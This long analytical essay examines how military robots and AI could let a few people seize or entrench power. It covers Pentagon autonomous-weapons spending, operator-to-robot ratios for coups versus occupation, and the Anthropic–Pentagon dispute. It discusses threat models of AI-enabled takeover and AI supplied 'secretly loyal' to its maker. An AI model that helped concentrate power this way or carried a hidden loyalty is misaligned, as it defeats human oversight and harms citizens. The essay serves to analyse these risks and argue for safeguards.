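In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomous systems, drones and delivering supplies under attack in the 2027 fiscal year. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the budget documents include up to $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this may be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

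The increase is smaller than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion brings together all its work on unmanned systems for the first time, including training, operations and maintenance. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems the year before, which makes the rise fourfold. The money for training and maintenance also suggests that the Pentagon expects to keep using many people. Jules Hurst, the official in charge of the budget, told reporters that the future of combat lies in teams of people and machines.

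Congress may not provide most of the money. The administration put the bulk of the request into a separate $350 billion package, which lawmakers had not advanced when the Senate's defence bill appeared, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. The regular bills would give the group far less. The House committee approved $1 billion, about 2% of the request, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee proposed an additional $3 billion, about 5% of the request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December.

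Even the full amount would not necessarily buy one large robot army. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that drones now change within weeks, so ordering a large batch of one design makes little sense. A varied fleet would be harder for one person to control, unless all the machines ran the same AI model.

### What the American rules require

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. As of June 2026, Pentagon directive 3000.09 required reviews to make sure commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean a person approving every strike, or a person deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. Campaigners want a stricter standard of meaningful human control.

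On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September and called for annual reviews after that. It holds commanders and heads of agencies responsible for protecting civil liberties as AI improves. It also asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

That phrase protects against a rebellious general or a hacker better than it protects against a president. The president heads the American chain of command and is also best placed to attempt an executive coup. Forethought points out that today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, while human operators are responsible for using it legally. If AI replaced those operators and nothing else changed, no one would be left at the point of use to refuse an illegal order. Forethought would prefer systems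 that sometimes refuse even when a commander insists an order is lawful, but accepts that armies may be reluctant to trust machines with such judgments.

AI companies are also losing some of their ability to object. Anthropic supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, and fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order removes a possible obstacle to a president who wants weapons that will obey him without question, though it is reasonable to argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight.

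### A few battalions or a million people

Forethought says that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a few battalions would have perhaps 3,000. Davidson suggests that a loyal tenth of the army could be enough if the rest did nothing, which would be 20,000 soldiers in an army of 200,000.

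Holding a hostile country takes far more. James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, compared past operations in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). In some of the hardest, including the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, governments used about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 50 million, that is

50,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 1,000,000 people,

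or more than 300 times as many as the coup needed.

American military doctrine later adopted Quinlivan's ratio as a rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is thin. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) examined 171 campaigns against insurgents and found that governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but it found no support for 20 per 1,000 as a threshold. Commanders also tend to send more troops where the fighting is going badly, which makes it hard to tell how much the extra troops help. The figure of a million is therefore only a rough guide to the scale of the task.

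Quinlivan also describes much smaller forces. After the Second World War, the American constabulary in occupied Germany had about 2.2 members per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would need a force of 110,000.

The difference in scale matters most while robots still need operators. The table assumes that one robot replaces one soldier, and it counts only the operators.

| Robots per operator | Coup (3,000 robots) | Holding a quiet country (110,000) | Holding a hostile country (1,000,000) |
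|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 110,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 750 | 27,500 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 150 | 5,500 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

With one operator for every 20 robots, plotters would need 150 people. They could choose friends and relatives, and each would know that most of the others were committed. A ruler using the same technology to hold a hostile country would need the repair crews as well as 50,000 operators, many of them strangers to him with friends in the crowd.

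Automating part of an army could therefore help someone seize power years before automation let them keep it without human soldiers. This supports the view that the capabilities for seizing power will arrive first, even without hacking or persuasion. The argument also fits the earlier estimate of how fast factories could produce robots.

### Rulers who need only a guard

The weakness in this comparison is that most rulers don't govern a country in revolt. In a settled autocracy, people are used to obeying the courts, tax offices and police, and most will do so most of the time without soldiers present. The ruler could keep his human police and use robots only to protect himself from people who might remove him.

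Quinlivan studied such protection in a later article, *Coup-Proofing* (1999). Rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia built separate armed forces, loyal to the ruling family or group, alongside the regular army. These forces could be smaller than the army, as long as they were strong enough to fight disloyal units near important places such as the palace.

A few thousand robots could do the same job, and they would have no relatives in a rival clan and no commander who might want to take power himself. Keeping power this way takes about as many robots as seizing it. A sitting ruler could also get them more easily than someone plotting a takeover, since he could order them openly for his own protection and surround them with the human mechanics and guards he already employs.

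How much this narrows the gap depends on what threatens the ruler. A robot guard would protect him well against a plot by some of his officers, but less well against a general strike or protests in every city at once, when he would still need human police and soldiers. Protests took place in 31 Iranian provinces in January 2026, and 3,000 robots divided evenly among them would have come to fewer than 100 each.

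The robot guard therefore makes it possible to entrench rulers against coups early, well before there are enough robots to entrench them against the public. This seriously qualifies the argument from force size. Insiders have removed most of the authoritarian leaders who lost power, so protection against insiders alone could keep some rulers in office much longer.

### Soldiers who fight back

A small robot force could also lose. In the AXRP interview, Davidson conceded that plotters with a third of the army would fail if the other two-thirds all knew they were on the same side. The plotters would therefore have to keep the rest of the army unsure of who was on which side.

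Robots may be worse than soldiers at creating that uncertainty. When a battalion of soldiers occupies the capital, other commanders see that hundreds of colleagues have joined the coup and wonder how many more will follow. A battalion of robots shows only that somebody controls them. It may even suggest that the plotters couldn't find people to join them.

Robots also change what it costs to resist. The officers Singh describes don't want to fight their colleagues, but destroying a robot kills nobody. In the earlier example of two commanders, the first valued a joint stand for the government at 2, a joint stand for the coup at 1, and ending up on opposite sides at 0. Let *v* be what it is worth to him to resist when his colleague has gone along with the coup, and keep the other values. He then gives in once he thinks his colleague is more than

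2 / (3 − *v*)

likely to do so. With *v* at 0, the threshold is 67%, as before. If fighting machines is less terrible than fighting colleagues and *v* rises to 0.5, the threshold rises to 80%, so the coup becomes harder. But robots might also frighten him more, because soldiers may hesitate to fire on men they know and robots won't. If *v* falls to −1, he gives in at 50%.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well the robots fight. Soldiers who have seen a unit jam or outmanoeuvre the robots will be braver than those who have only seen the robots win. Plotters can also avoid the problem by using some human troops alongside the robots, which makes their claim of wide support believable. This requires fewer robots, but the plotters must again recruit people, any of whom might give the plot away.

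Plotters would also have to get the robots to the capital. An army buys most of its robots for foreign wars and keeps them at bases or near a border, with their ammunition stored separately. Plotters without lawful command would have to move them without alerting anyone, while a president could give a reason for the move, such as a parade or a terrorist threat. Using robots therefore suits an executive coup better than a plot by junior officers.

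### Forecasts and signs to watch

Two generals have made rough guesses about how much of their countries' forces could be robotic. In 2020 General Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, suggested that the army of the 2030s might have 120,000 members, of which 30,000 could be robots. In 2024 General Mark Milley, who had recently retired as the top American officer, guessed that a quarter to a third of the US military would be robotic within 10 to 15 years. Neither said how many of the machines would work without operators.

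Carter's 30,000 robots would be ten times the number needed for the coup in the earlier example. Britain had about 67 million people at the time, so even at the low troop ratio of occupied Germany, holding it would take about 147,000 people, about five times as many as his robots. If he is roughly right, Britain would have more than enough robots for a coup but too few to hold the country on their own.

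American plans set firmer dates but are vaguer about what the machines will be able to do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027. Officials have since set interim deadlines for the preparations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge have promised in a letter that the military will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on their performance in exercises and combat, and that no system will be "declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

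The number of robots that armies own will be the easiest sign to track, but, as with police robots, the number that each operator controls will matter more. The operators' role also matters, because those who must approve each shot can still refuse. If they only watch several screens and can press a stop button, a plotter may need to persuade only the person who starts the mission.

The most worrying development for a seizure of power would be armed robots stationed permanently in a capital, especially under an officer who reports directly to the head of state. Who commands them could matter more than how many there are. The planned American command is meant mainly to develop and supply autonomous systems, and most of the buying would stay with the army, navy and air force. If a single commander could instead give orders to armed robots across all the services, one person could control enough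 force for a coup. It will also matter whether the revised directive requires autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders or only to obey the chain of command.

The signs for entrenchment are less dramatic and will probably come later. An army would have to show that robots can keep order in a town for months, make arrests without killing people, and recover and repair one another when they break down. It would then have to show that they can do all this without human operators or mechanics.

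## What the order of arrival means for risk in the next few years

If robots can take a capital years before they can hold a country, whoever uses them will spend those years depending on human soldiers, police and officials. How much protection this gives depends on how long the gap lasts and how often such rulers fall. Let *h* be the chance that a ruler without the tools for entrenchment loses power in a given year, and *G* the number of years until those tools arrive. The chance that the ruler is still in office by then is

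(1 − *h*)^*G*.

Dictatorships since 2000 have typically lasted nearly 25 years, so an average one has roughly a 4% chance of losing power each year. It would have an 82% chance of surviving a five-year gap between the arrival of AI that can seize power and AI that can keep it. New rulers are probably easier to remove. If their yearly chance of losing power is 20%, they have a 33% chance of surviving a five-year gap, but still an 80% chance of surviving a one-year gap. A gap therefore offers little protection unless it is long and people use it to push the ruler out.

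### If tools for seizing power come first

The people who gain most are those who can use a strong model before anyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that AI companies run some models internally without releasing them. Company executives, and any officials they give access to, can therefore be the first to use a new hacking or planning tool.

But executives have no troops and no legal authority. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), ranks AI companies fourth among the groups he worries about, behind three kinds of government, and says they mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Officers command soldiers, but the models they can get may refuse to help with a coup. A plot that joined executives and officers would be stronger than either group alone, though each side would have to reveal its plans to the other. Heads of government are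 better placed than either group because they already have authority over the army and can press companies for access. Outsiders are worst placed, since they usually have to wait for a public release or an open model, which defenders can use too.

The new ruler would then be roughly where Rawlings was in January 1982, short of willing officials and unsure of the army. This order probably does the least lasting harm of the three, because people can still refuse to cooperate. But it could also bring more coup attempts, and a failed attempt can start a civil war. The ruler would also control the state's budget and could order surveillance systems and robots, so the gap might close sooner than under the old government.

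### If tools for keeping power come first

Sitting rulers gain most from this order of arrival because they already hold power. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list, since it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarian rule may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

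In democracies the main danger would be an executive coup. A president could buy monitoring software to fight crime and later use it on judges, legislators and his own officials. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but Amodei warns that a government could get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. He puts democracies with advanced AI second on his list of actors that might use AI to seize power, ahead of most dictatorships.

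Officers and outsiders would find it harder to seize power, because software that monitors their messages makes plotting more dangerous. Company leaders would matter mostly as suppliers, who could refuse to sell a system or sell one secretly loyal to themselves.

An executive coup of this kind might also have no clear moment when people would know to resist. In December 2024, South Koreans went to the National Assembly because they knew soldiers were there. A government that adds one data source a month to its monitoring system gives people no such signal, and the journalists and officials most likely to notice would be among the first it watched.

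### If both come together

Automated AI research could shrink the gap to months. If *h* is 20% a year and the gap is three months, the new ruler has about a 95% chance of lasting until the tools for keeping power arrive. Opponents would have little time to reverse the seizure, so they would have to prevent it.

The leaders of the company that is ahead in AI research would be best placed to seize power, along with any head of government who could take control of that company. Military officers would lose their main value to plotters once robots could do their soldiers' work. Outsiders with last year's open model might be many generations behind.

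Courts and parliaments would struggle to keep up with faster AI progress. Anthropic began challenging a Pentagon blacklisting in March 2026, and the case was still open more than eight months later. If AI progress ran at ten times its current pace, AI would advance during a case of that length by as much as it would in about seven years at today's rate.

Davidson's fear about the near future depends on this order. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was "10% or something", compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends alone. He expects AI to improve faster than it has so far, sees almost no interest in regulating AI companies, and thinks the president is already succeeding in expanding his powers.

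Davidson said there was a risk of somebody using AI to take power in the next five years, but he gave no figure. He said he wouldn't think so if it weren't for the possibility of AI research speeding itself up. He described a scenario that he said nobody could rule out, in which AI automates AI research within three years and a few people control superintelligent AI a year later. In the fifth year, somebody uses it to take power through robot soldiers, political capture or the gradual removal of checks on power.

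It is tempting to work out a five-year figure from the 30-year one. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

1 − 0.9^(5/30) ≈ 1.7% over five years.

But Davidson expects the risk to be highest while AI spreads through the government and the army. If those systems are built to maintain a balance of power, he thinks coups could become much less likely than they are today. Most of his 10% therefore falls in the period when AI is spreading, whenever that comes. The forecasters who in 2025 put the chance of a large acceleration by 2029 at 8% or 20% would presumably expect most of the danger to be more than five years away. The 10% is also one researcher's guess, made in conversation and not based on a model.

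### Concentrated power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the report on AI-enabled coups with Davidson, thinks a handful of people could end up with power even if nobody seizes it. She told 80,000 Hours that she takes military coups seriously but gives more weight than Davidson does to two other processes. First, AI could make a few companies or people extremely rich while most workers lose their bargaining power. Second, rapid change or powerful people who deliberately spread confusion could erode what she calls epistemics, people's ability to understand what is happening around them.

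In Hadshar's example, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the large technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best state benefits. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that people who had fought for political rights would let anyone take them away. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but worried that it would stop affecting important decisions. Like Binder, she compared the result to countries that depend on oil revenue. Norway has oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the money came. But Hadshar recalled that oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70%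 in the Gulf states. If AI provided nearly all of a government's revenue, Norway might be a poor guide.

This kind of power is not seized at a particular moment, so the question of which phase comes first hardly applies. There is no coup for officers to refuse to join, and a rule against disloyal robots would do nothing about an oligarch's influence over party nominations. It is less of a danger in the next few years, however, because its extreme form depends on AI replacing most human work. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect some further concentration of power but nothing unprecedented.

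### Four tools and too few fingers on the button

Amodei lists four uses of AI that could help autocrats, without saying which will arrive first. The first is fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen. The second is surveillance that reads a country's communications and picks out disloyal people. The third is propaganda from AI that learns about its users over years and gradually shapes their opinions. The fourth is strategic advice, a "virtual Bismarck" that would help a leader use the other three.

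Amodei treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a government's own citizens as "bright red lines" that democracies should never cross. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear about them is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In the earlier example of a coup with 3,000 robots, 30 operators were enough if each controlled 100. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee such systems.

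Amodei runs a company that sells AI to governments, and critics question his motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt open models. It also notes that Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. Neither point shows that he is wrong about the number of operators, which readers can check for themselves.

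### Which safeguards have to come first

A safeguard has to be in place before the capability it restrains can affect who holds power. Because these capabilities arrive at different times, their safeguards have different deadlines, two of which have probably passed.

| Safeguard | Needed before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for hacking tools | AI can break into well-defended government networks | Shown in tests without human defenders; already works on poorly defended targets |
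| Access rules for planning tools | AI can outplan experienced political organisers | No public test |
| Limits on domestic surveillance | Police and ministries use AI monitoring widely | Several countries already do |
| Command rules for military AI | Armies deploy robots that need few or no operators | People still control nearly all armed robots |

For hacking tools, Forethought wants companies to have security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from getting a model without safeguards. It also wants them to tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, and to share capabilities with several independent groups. Davidson would share planning capabilities too, for instance by giving the same strategic tools to rival political parties and different parts of government. Planning tools look safer to share than hacking tools, because rival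 parties with good strategic tools balance each other, while each extra group with a hacking tool is another that could attack a hospital. It makes more sense to share hacking tools with the people who defend networks.

Limits on surveillance are late in China and Russia, where the police already use surveillance systems against protesters and minorities. The United States still has a legal gap to close. Amodei thinks the constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. That used to matter little because nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Such limits are easier to enforce before agencies combine their data, because an outsider can hardly confirm that every copy of a database has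 been deleted.

Rules on who commands military AI have the latest deadline, but they may also take the longest to agree on. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second rule is awkward for a country whose president commands all the armed forces. Davidson says a robot army loyal to the American president would violate the principles of the constitution but might not be clearly illegal, because nobody has written laws for such a technology. Congress could, for example, require a judge's approval before armed robots operate inside the country.

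Qureshi suggested that slow military purchasing would leave plenty of time. Hadshar replied that the slowness made her more worried, because an army that adopts AI slowly gets little practice at vetting it and may then have to rush. She noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. Her answer is a good reason to write the rules while armies are still buying small numbers of robots that people control.

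### Anthropic against the Pentagon

An American dispute over two of Amodei's four tools shows how such limits fare when a government objects to them. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic asked for two exceptions.

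Anthropic gave different reasons for the two exceptions. It said that mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights, an objection that would apply however good the technology became. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, and that objection could stop applying as the models improve.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said he was having the Pentagon designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. The Pentagon did so in March under two laws, which let it keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own systems.

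The courts then disagreed. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under the second law the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could get people killed. The majority thought that fear was reasonable and held that the law didn't require Anthropic to have bad intentions, but the dissenting judge thought it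 did.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government asked the court on 18 November to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026),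 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two sides also describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for.

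The Pentagon has a serious argument, since soldiers in combat need to know their equipment will work. But the appeals court's reasoning could undermine military AI that refuses illegal orders, the most important safeguard against an executive coup. If a government can exclude a model because it might refuse an order, it could exclude one built to refuse illegal orders. The refusals in this case weren't of illegal orders, so a court might still decide differently if a government objected to a model only because it obeyed the law.

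OpenAI has kept similar limits without a public break with the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The company published these terms in July, a month after the White House ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want such limits. The Pentagon may therefore object less to the limits themselves than to how Anthropic wanted to word or enforce them. It may also enforce the White House order later. OpenAI says companies should inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the most dangerous uses.

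### Whether leaders would remove the safeguards

All these safeguards are open to the objection that the people they bind are often powerful enough to remove them. A president who wants loyal robots can dismiss the officers who insist on command rules, and a chief executive can order staff to switch off monitoring. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

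Forethought argues that no single person can remove some safeguards, such as terms of service that the software itself enforces or oversight by other parts of government. It adds that others are harder to abandon if they cost little and people understand the reasons for them. It also suggests that a leader may think of seizing power only when he sees a clear opportunity, so safeguards could keep some leaders from ever considering an attempt.

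The Anthropic dispute tests the first part of this reply. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic drop its limits, but it could stop using Claude and buy elsewhere. By May 2026 it had agreed to use AI products from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. A government that wants to escape a limit needs just one supplier with a good enough model to give way. If each of eight suppliers had a 90% chance of holding to the limit, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would hold is 0.9^8 ≈ 43%.

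Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers protects an army from one company's secret loyalty, but it also makes it easier to get around any one company's refusal. A law that applied the same limits to every supplier would avoid this problem. It would also answer the complaint, which Davidson partly shares, that private companies shouldn't dictate terms to an elected government. He suggests that companies could instead justify monitoring as a check on unreliable AI, since it would also catch illegal orders.

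A president could ignore a law or persuade Congress to repeal it. But doing so would take time, attract attention, and warn soldiers and officials while they could still refuse to cooperate. The warning would be more useful if the tools for seizing power arrived well before the robots that could replace those people than if both arrived within months of each other.

Forethought's last argument is that even powerful people have reason to want these rules while they don't know who will control the strongest AI. This argument is most convincing where power changes hands regularly. A governing party that may lose the next election has a selfish reason to limit the president's control over armed robots, because an opponent could soon be president.
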